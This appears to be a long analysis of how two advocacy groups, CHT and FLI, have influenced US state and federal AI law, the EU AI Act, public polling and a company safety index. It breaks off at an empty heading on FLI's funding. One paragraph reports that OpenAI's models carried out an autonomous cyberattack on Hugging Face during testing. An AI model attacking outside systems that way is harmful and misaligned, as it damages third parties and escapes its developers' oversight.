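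An order like this cannot repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute can override a state law, but a president cannot, and an agency can do so only with power Congress has given it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since that December and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

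Even a legally unsound threat can deter a state. Early in 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed a Republican's AI transparency bill, and the bill did not pass. Most states seem to have been harder to deter. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after the order, they were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations, again asking for a law to override state AI rules. The December order had said that the recommendations should spare state laws on child safety. CHT's proposals for teenagers' chatbots were therefore less at risk of being overridden than the laws on frontier developers, which matter more to FLI.

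A second executive order, in June, set up voluntary pre-deployment testing, in which developers share models with the government before release so that officials can assess the risks to national security and cybersecurity.

### What Congress has done since

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined rules like those in California, New York and Illinois with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Auditors would have had to judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, which Illinois does not require of them.

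The draft drew criticism from many sides. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition from industry, civil society and labour. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption of state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

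Although three years is much shorter than ten, the word "development" could have created a problem for CHT. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, while one that required changes to a model's training might not. Chatbots declare affection largely because of how they are trained. A state could have kept requiring warnings and age checks, but a rule against chatbots that claim to miss their users might have counted as regulating development.

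The sponsors introduced a revised bill on 23 July that narrowed the preemption but did not remove it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation called the new version an improvement but objected that it gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

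Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a broader draft bill that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Both groups would find it hard to reject, because CHT has wanted a federal duty of care for years, and a power to block releases is closer to FLI's declaration than anything a state has enacted. But that power would do little if officials never used it, and the states would already have lost their own AI laws.

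The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats will control Congress, unless both chambers pass it first. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) argues that Democratic control could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states.

### Is there really a patchwork?

In his December order, Trump warned of "50 discordant" sets of state rules, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors make the same argument more mildly. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as wanting to give developers "clear rules of the road". The cost of following many different rules falls hardest on small companies, which have few lawyers. Another objection is democratic: if every developer follows California's rules nationwide, people in Texas live under a law made by legislators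 they cannot vote out.

CHT's Furlong said on the podcast that he wants federal standards eventually, but that states can act faster and are closer to their constituents. Carlton said companies had "weaponized" the idea of a patchwork of state laws to block regulation of any kind. She added that most state bills deal with things like chatbots, which have no obvious bearing on competition with China.

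Her description was wrong for 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classed only 3.8% of that year's bills as chatbot bills, while the largest category, government's own use of AI, made up 14.6%. Her conclusion has more support, since 2.9% of the bills concerned frontier or foundation models, the technology most relevant to a race with China.

The same research suggests that counting bills makes the patchwork look bigger than it is. Some trackers counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, but the forum found 210 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. By October, governors had signed 11 of those and were considering nine more.

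Frontier developers face especially little variation between state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they already work as a national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Capitol News Illinois reported, so no large developer can ignore them. Levi and colleagues, who are also commercial lawyers, still call the laws an "emerging patchwork". But a company with $500 million in revenue can meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere, which also satisfies California's 15-day deadline.

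Small companies have more reason to complain about laws on chatbots and hiring software, because those laws apply to far more businesses and their definitions vary more. The Great American AI Act would mostly have left those laws alone and overridden the three other laws that are already most alike.

### What would count as influence

Political scientists have tried for decades to measure lobbyists' influence. In a 2008 review of research on the European Union, Andreas Dür described three approaches: reconstructing how a decision was made, asking participants who they thought was influential, and comparing what each group wanted with what it got. Participants may exaggerate their own influence or that of their allies. Comparing wishes with results can also overstate a group's influence, because the group may have got what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its work.

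The best evidence that a group influenced a particular law would be distinctive wording in the law that the group had published before the bill existed. The closest example from either group is the AI LEAD Act, whose definition of a developer matches CHT's framework word for word, but Congress has not passed that bill. An amendment that follows a group's request is also good evidence, especially if the sponsor credits the group. Testimony proves only that a committee heard the group, and a press release celebrating a law is almost worthless as evidence. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a group worked on and the amount it spent, but nobody has to report whether the lobbying worked.

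There is fairly good evidence that groups influenced the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors took comments on their draft for seven weeks and then narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI audits, praised the narrower preemption and credited the sponsors with "substantial engagement and feedback" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Comparing the two texts shows what changed after the groups complained, but not which group's complaint led to the changes.

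Research also suggests that the groups are more likely to win when they defend existing law than when they ask for a new one. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for their 2009 book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Most of the time policy didn't change, and the better-funded side won less often than one might expect. In the preemption fight, CHT and FLI were defending the existing powers of the states, so their opponents had to get something through Congress. The moratorium might well have failed without either group, since 260 state legislators and nearly the whole Senate also opposed it.

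### Applying the test to state laws

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and State Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report for the new bill. Outside organisations can formally sponsor bills in California, and SB 53's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project. FLI was not a sponsor, although it had written its October 2023 letter with Encode, then called Encode Justice. FLI welcomed SB 53 as a landmark a few days after Newsom signed it. At most, this suggests that FLI helped an ally that did much of the work on the bill.

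New York's RAISE Act is better evidence of the limits of the safety movement's influence. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #57* explains that the version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to withhold unreasonably risky models. That version was closer to FLI's position than any other frontier AI bill a state legislature had passed since Newsom's veto.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The final text, from March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls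 it "narrower and less punitive". The rewrite removed the duty to hold back risky models and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million.

Supporters did get something in return. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amended act creates an office in the state's financial regulator with the power to make rules. New York could therefore tighten its requirements without another vote. But the people who wanted the state to stop dangerous releases did not have the most influence over the final text.

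The groups' influence on the Illinois law is harder to judge because nearly all sides say they approve of it. The Future of Life Institute called it America's strongest AI safety bill, and Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law* (2026) called it "industry-supported". If both the campaigners and the companies wanted a law, comparing what they wanted with what passed cannot show how much influence each had.

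CHT's strongest claim to have influenced a law concerns SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, with CHT's support. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill three months later, and Garcia campaigned for it alongside him. CHT can reasonably say that it helped bring her son's death to legislators' attention.

CHT can claim less credit for what SB 243 contains. The law does not restrict human-like design, and Common Sense Media withdrew its support after late amendments weakened the bill. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children's access to companion chatbots unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. The vetoed bill was the closest to CHT's own proposal, and it failed even though CHT's side had a sympathetic witness and a receptive governor.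 Newsom thought it might end up banning minors from using such products altogether.

Age checks are an example of a change for which campaigners could get too much credit. Harris said on a podcast that "many of us" had worked for more than a decade to get them onto Apple's devices. Apple expanded them as Utah and Texas were passing laws that required app stores to check users' ages. Meta had publicly supported that approach, which puts the main burden on Apple and Google instead of on Meta's own apps.

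### FLI's partnership with Florida

FLI's clearest role in state policy is in Florida, though it did not involve a statute. On 9 March 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from AI, according to FLI's *Artificial Intelligence*. The agencies and FLI would write a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI, aimed at dangerous companion apps.

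FLI's part here is on record, because the governor's directive named it. FLI probably did not change DeSantis's mind, because he had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and had already proposed his own AI legislation. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described this pattern in a 2006 paper on lobbying as a "legislative subsidy", arguing that lobbyists mostly supply labour and expertise to politicians who already agree with them, so that those politicians can do more. Without such help, the governor's staff might never have found the time to write a curriculum about chatbots.

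The curriculum could be useful quickly, since a counsellor who knows to ask about chatbots may learn something the caller would not have mentioned. The form has a more limited use. If 300 parents report that an app harmed their child, officials will know which apps to investigate, but they won't know whether those children are typical. Publicity about the form would also increase the number of reports, even if harm had not increased.

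Another governor could end the arrangement as easily as DeSantis began it. A statute would last longer, and in July 2026 FLI published a paper titled *AI Child Safety Act*. If a state enacts its wording in 2027, researchers will be able to trace that wording to the paper. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used software to match the American Legislative Exchange Council's model bills with state laws, and found that legislators with little staff or experience relied on the bills most. This suggests that FLI may do better in small legislatures than in Sacramento or Albany.

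### FLI and the EU's AI Act

FLI's strongest claim to have influenced a major law concerns the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI according to its intended use, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer could have escaped most of the duties, which would have fallen instead on a hospital or bank that built on the model.

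The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked the EU to close this gap during the Commission's consultation in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. FLI still lists bringing general-purpose systems into the AI Act and widening the Act's ban on manipulation as two key recommendations from this work.

At first, the member states wanted to largely exempt general-purpose systems, as their text of November 2021 would have done. A revised version in May 2022 gave developers duties, and Google and Microsoft lobbied to leave most of the responsibility with the businesses that used their models. ChatGPT's release then made the exemption much harder to defend. Even so, France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace binding rules for the most capable models with codes of conduct. They failed, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

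FLI deserves some credit for this. It asked early instead of just following the news, and it got much of what it wanted despite lobbying by large companies. That opposition makes this a better test of influence than Illinois, where the industry was on the same side. But academics and other campaign groups wanted the same change, and FLI does not say which officials took up its suggestion. It may have helped put the problem on the agenda, but ChatGPT probably had more effect on the outcome.

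The final Act partly matches FLI's recommendation on manipulation. The first draft banned subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups. FLI wanted the ban to include any manipulative technique, and the final Act covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive ones. FLI also wanted the ban to cover harm to society, but the Act requires significant harm to a person or a group of people. A system that slowly made elections less honest, without measurably injuring anyone, might therefore remain legal.

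FLI is now working on enforcement. In April and November 2026 it sent the Commission comments on draft rules for evaluating AI models and for proceedings against companies that break the law. These rules attract far less attention than the Act did, and fewer groups have staff who understand them, so a small organisation may have a better chance of changing them.

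## How have voters, politicians and companies responded?

Neither group can pass laws, so showing public support helps them. FLI released polls alongside both its 2025 statement on superintelligence and its 2026 declaration. These polls and others from different organisations show that most Americans want AI regulated. They are much weaker evidence that Americans want superintelligence banned, because people's answers depend heavily on which alternative the pollster offers.

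### FLI's poll of February 2026

FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, two weeks before it announced the declaration. The questionnaire, Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), includes six pairs of opposing statements. In the broadest pair, 80% preferred the statement that opens with "AI should serve people, not replace them" and includes calls for human control, limits on concentrated power, protection for children, privacy rights and accountable companies. Another 10% preferred the statement that opens with "AI progress should move fast, with freedom to build and deploy powerful systems" and includes the claim that heavy rules slow innovation. The rest were unsure.

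The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) calls this result "a clear public mandate". The agreement between the parties is striking, with 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters choosing Statement A. But each statement combines half a dozen policies. Someone who wanted strict rules for children's chatbots and light rules for everything else had to choose one statement or say they weren't sure. Statement B also mentions the benefits of AI without naming any. On narrower subjects, such as monopolies or AI companions for children, between 11% and 16% chose the lighter-touch side.

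For its best-known demand, FLI asked people how far they agreed with a single statement rather than a pair. The statement was that developing superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on how to do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. FLI reports 69% agreement, which combines the 45% who strongly agreed and the 24% who somewhat agreed. Another 9% disagreed, and 24% were unsure.

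This is an easier test than a paired choice, because respondents didn't see the case against a prohibition, and some people agree with almost any statement a pollster shows them. The statement also didn't define superintelligence, which may help explain why more people were unsure about the prohibition than about an off-switch for powerful systems. For the off-switch, 83% were in support and 14% were unsure.

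### Sampling error and wording

For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. With 1,004 people, the margin is at most 3.1 percentage points, and for a result of 69% it is 2.9 points.

FLI reports a larger margin, 4.7 points, because it weighted the answers to match the electorate. When some answers count for more than others, the sample is less precise than its size suggests. Dividing 4.7 by 3.1 and squaring the result gives about 2.3, so FLI's sample was roughly as precise as a random sample of 435 people. Weighting also widens the margin in independent polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults and reported a margin of about 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 from the simple formula.

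A lead of 60 points is far larger than either margin of error. However, the formula for those margins covers only random sampling error. It doesn't account for any differences in opinion between people who join online survey panels and other voters, or for the effect of the question on the answers.

Support for a proposal can depend heavily on which alternative a poll offers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favours AI safeguards, asked 1,007 likely voters to compare three policies for the most advanced AI, two at a time: no regulation, mandatory safety and security standards, and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the ban easily beat no regulation but lost badly to mandatory standards.

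| Poll | Proposal | For | Against, or for the alternative | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms people at most tasks | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| FLI, February 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | 69% | 9% | 24% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Don't build AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 82% | 8% | 10% |
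| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban more powerful AI, or have no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban more powerful AI, or require safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% | about 7% |

Support for the same ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed, about nine times FLI's reported margin of error. Support for banning a local data centre fell less, from 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules to 38% when it was one with safeguards.

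The 21% measures support for the AI Policy Institute's ban, which would stop the next ordinary model from any leading company. FLI would stop only superintelligence, so the figure doesn't measure support for its proposal. But the 69% doesn't prove that voters want a prohibition, because FLI's poll didn't offer them the choice of strict standards, and they might have been just as happy with those.

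The independent polls in the table also use favourable wording. The question in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, from the commercial polling company Verasight, began with the statement that "some experts" had proposed the pause, and it included no argument against one. The September poll asked about an actual bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 63% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats supported it. Overall support was almost the same as in FLI's poll, but opposition was nearly three times as high. People may find it easier to oppose a bill than a principle, though the two questions also differ in other ways.

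In surveys by Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, 56% of voters were worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52% were worried that they or a relative would lose a job for any reason in that time. The first figure shouldn't be higher, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. Naming a cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

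### Testing the 95% claim

Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence came from the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible", but 12% opposed strong regulation.

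The full analysis by the Future of Life Institute (2025) is more careful than Tegmark, the institute's president, was. Just under a tenth of people were "bought in", meaning they wanted AI that matches experts to arrive either as fast as possible or through normal business processes. Another 57% thought nobody should develop such AI, or not until it was safe and controllable. About a third fell into neither group, but Tegmark's figure counts them as opponents of a race.

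The paired questions of 2026 are a better test because people could reject the unregulated option. In FLI's poll 80% did so, and in the AI Policy Institute's 78% did. Tegmark exaggerated the majority, but he could accurately say that about four in five American voters prefer regulation to an unregulated race and only about one in ten prefer the race.

### How much do voters care?

A voter can want AI regulated and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Each month, Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 around 1% or fewer named advancing technology. Pollsters who ask only about AI can't detect how few people would raise the subject unprompted.

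There are signs that AI is becoming a more important political issue. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expect it to matter more in politics, although this is a prediction and not a statement of their own priorities. The worry is mostly about work. Quinnipiac University (2026), whose polls are independent of both groups, found in March that 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. On human control, Quinnipiac found that even if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a person at reading medical scans, 81% would want to rely on both and only 3% on the AI alone.

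This suggests that people want what FLI calls "keeping humans in charge" even when they are told the machine is better, and that candidates would win more votes by campaigning on AI and jobs than on superintelligence.

Voters' concern about AI varies more by age than by party. The share who are more concerned than excited about AI rises from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over, according to the AI Policy Institute. Democrats and Republicans are nine points apart.

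### How the press received the declaration

Reporters were more interested in who had signed the declaration than in how its principles would work. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, began its March article by mentioning Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups, and quoted Tegmark on how rare such a coalition is in a polarised country. It named three measures: a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI content and criminal liability for executives. It also noted that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

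TechCrunch, which covers start-ups, ran the headline "A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen". That doubt was fair at the time. FLI had assembled an impressive list of allies, but none of them had authority over AI laboratories.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. It counted more than 650 participants, while the New York Times reported several hundred. Stan (2026), in *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*, reported that Sanders told them, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." Tegmark had used the same image in July.

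Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI needed stronger oversight but disagreed on how to get it. Sanders, who had announced his bill with Casar earlier that month, asked President Trump to use his summit with Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." He also wanted to cut China off from American chips.

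A treaty and a chip embargo can be compatible. In Aguirre's scheme, countries that refuse to join the treaty lose access to the best chips. But if the United States imposed the embargo before a treaty and offered nothing in return for a pause, China would have more reason to build its own chips and less reason to accept inspections. Two politicians appearing at the same event is therefore weak evidence that they would vote for the same law.

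Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, but the Assembly was only one of several possible influences. Sanders had held a Senate briefing on AI's dangers the week before, in which Tegmark took part, and the heads of several AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. FLI helped to publicize the idea when politicians were already moving towards it.

None of the speakers' main requests has succeeded. The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and the week after the Assembly, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

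### Did FLI's movement win the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress in November. Two days after the vote, Kleinman (2026) declared on FLI's behalf in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who "took money from Silicon Valley".

He named no candidate, race or margin, so his claim can't be checked as stated. The national result doesn't show whether he was right either. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since 1946 except 1998 and 2002, and 52% of the voters FLI polled in February disapproved of Trump's performance. Many Democrats who favoured AI rules would have won in such a year even if nobody had mentioned AI.

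A proper test would compare candidates from the same party in similar seats. It would support Kleinman's argument if those who campaigned for AI rules did better than expected from their state's usual vote and the national swing, and those backed by the industry did worse. Even so, polls suggest that Republicans and Democrats mostly agree on AI safeguards, so a candidate gains little by promising them when the opponent does too.

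The money was also less one-sided than Kleinman implied, because some candidates he would call pro-human had Silicon Valley funding behind them too. Leading the Future, a political committee that wanted light national rules instead of separate state laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

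The industry's spending is not evidence of success either. A political committee can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway, and a large donation can deter legislators from taking up an issue without changing any votes. Leading the Future's initial commitments were more than twelve times what FLI planned to spend on its *Protect What's Human* advertisements, so the election at least shows that the industry could not secure a Democratic defeat in Congress through spending alone.

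### The Trump administration's response

White House officials were hostile to FLI's central concern from the start. In October 2025, Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had dismissed existential risk from AI, and that David Sacks, then his AI adviser, had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering".

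Trump has since been less consistent. On 14 September 2026, the day before the Assembly, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". In October he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, and in early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

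Bannon had asked for executive action to slow AI down. He might call the task force a start, but Trump has not ordered any company to slow down. The administration used to deny that AI is dangerous and now accepts that some of it might be, but its position is still far from both roadmaps. It has also kept seeking federal preemption, although only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar states from regulating AI.

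### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute puts pressure on companies directly through its *AI Safety Index*. In its summary of the summer 2026 edition, the institute says it wants to make companies' practices comparable and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

FLI's staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, using company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, from A+ to F, and could weight the indicators as they liked. FLI averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

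| Company | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The last column concerns plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers gave the three leading companies some credit for research but thought none had a credible plan. One objected to companies relying on inspecting a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". Under current harms, reviewers marked xAI down over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

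The reviewers also found gaps in testing that the overall scores and the companies' publicity don't show. No company had run a controlled trial of how much the models FLI selected help people cause serious harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This matters to FLI because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

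### Objections to the grades

The most quoted result, that no company scored above a C+, depends on how FLI rounds. On its scale a B− is worth 2.7 and a C+ 2.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, which is much closer to a B−, but FLI rounds down to a C+. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B−, OpenAI a C+ and xAI a D−. FLI also gives OpenAI a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text. The numerical scores are therefore more informative than the letter grades.

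The choice of reviewers is a more serious problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of them share FLI's concern about advanced AI. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sharon Li also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as did Encode, the organisation that a fifth reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded and leads. FLI says it chose people without conflicts of interest. They may well have no financial conflicts, and experts on AI risk with no views about it would be hard to find, but a panel with two or three sceptics would be more convincing. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether the reviewers agreed.

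Companies also gain credit for cooperating with FLI. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed the 2025 superintelligence statement. If every indicator had equal weight, each would be a sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from an F to an A on the endorsement would add about 0.07 points, a small amount but more than Anthropic needed for a B−.

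Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download. It said that its customers add their own safeguards and that open models are a check on a few companies "deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The criticism is partly fair, because FLI grades companies on preventing people from removing safeguards, which a company cannot do once it has released its model's weights. But Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and they scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Mistral had published no safety framework and did poorly on safety benchmarks, and it could fix both while still releasing open models.

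FLI also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies disclose, or easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model behaves. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would learn more from tests of both in a hospital.

### Has the Index changed any company?

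Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part showed companies cared. Five of the nine companies answered it, compared with almost none at first, but five also answered the previous edition, and xAI stopped answering this year. The survey has had a modest effect, since Meta and Google DeepMind used it to share details of unpublished whistleblowing policies.

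Companies' scores have hardly moved. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave a top score of 2.64 in summer 2025 and 2.66 a year later. FLI changed some of the indicators and reviewers in between, so even larger differences would be hard to interpret. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but FLI notes that several companies did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so Meta might have done the same work for regulators anyway.

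Companies have gone backwards on the practice FLI cares about most. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came near certain danger levels, in some cases because competitors might not pause too. Russell, speaking for the launch of FLI's summer edition, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Reputational pressure seems able to get companies to publish policies, which requires little sacrifice, but it did not stop these four from weakening or dropping pledges that might have made them lose their lead.

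### The slowdown calls of 2026

The same companies were also discussing a joint slowdown. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was unimpressed, because each offer depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of them offered to go first or said what would start or end a pause. FLI's 2023 letter had run into the same problem of getting companies to stop together, which the companies were now describing themselves.

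On 28 July, more than 1,100 of their employees went further and asked the American government, in an open letter, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. This is close to FLI's request that governments invest in ways to verify limits on AI. An employee could sign the letter while thinking that development should continue at full speed until the tools exist, because it is not a request to stop now.

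Recent events explain the letter better than FLI's campaign does. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. A few days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack during testing. People who worked on such models could see without FLI's help that something had gone wrong.

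Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. In November he set out what a law might contain:

- Leading laboratories would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them.
- The government could block a training run that it judged too risky.
- A laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one.

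Much of Amodei's plan matches the roadmaps. CHT and FLI both want outside testing, and the power to block training resembles the review before development that FLI's declaration demands. FLI wants to prohibit autonomous recursive self-improvement by AI, while Amodei would only delay it with a waiting period. He also opposes a general pause. His plan would let a laboratory build a superintelligence in stages if it waited between stages and the government did not object, whereas FLI's declaration would not let it begin until scientists and the public had agreed.

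Similar proposals don't show that Amodei borrowed from either group, because outside testing was a standard demand of AI policy researchers years before either roadmap, and he has led a laboratory with its own safety rules since 2021. It is easier to find FLI's allies praising the companies than the reverse. Krueger welcomed the chief executives' "gestures towards coordinating a pause or slowdown", but said they still weren't telling people how urgent the danger was. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. FLI has an interest in disproving that, because a plan close to its own will be harder to pass if voters see it as Anthropic's.

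### The attorneys general

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and attorneys general from eight more states followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

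These suits come closer than any statute to CHT's second principle, because officials are trying to hold the company, not its users, responsible for foreseeable harm. They also fit FLI's demand that developers be liable for misrepresenting their products. Unlike a bereaved family, a state can sue on behalf of all its residents, and it doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death if it can show that the company misled its customers.

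The states didn't need a roadmap to come up with the idea of suing AI companies over misleading safety claims. They have sued other companies over such claims for decades, most famously the tobacco companies in the 1990s, and 44 attorneys general had already warned AI companies in August 2025 about harm to children. Florida's governor had begun working with the Future of Life Institute three months before his state sued, but that partnership did not cover litigation.

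CHT has the better claim to have indirectly influenced the states' lawsuits. It helped two families sue in the Garcia and Raine cases, which put detailed evidence about chatbots and suicide into public court files long before the states sued. An attorney general's staff could read those files to see what a company had known and what its chatbot had said. Any influence CHT had this way would have come from work it did before it had published a roadmap.

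## What do critics say about the groups, and what would they do instead?

Critics of CHT and FLI ask who pays for the groups, who chose them to speak for the public, and whether their warnings are sound. Some want tougher treatment of AI companies than either group does, while others want hardly any regulation.

### FLI's money

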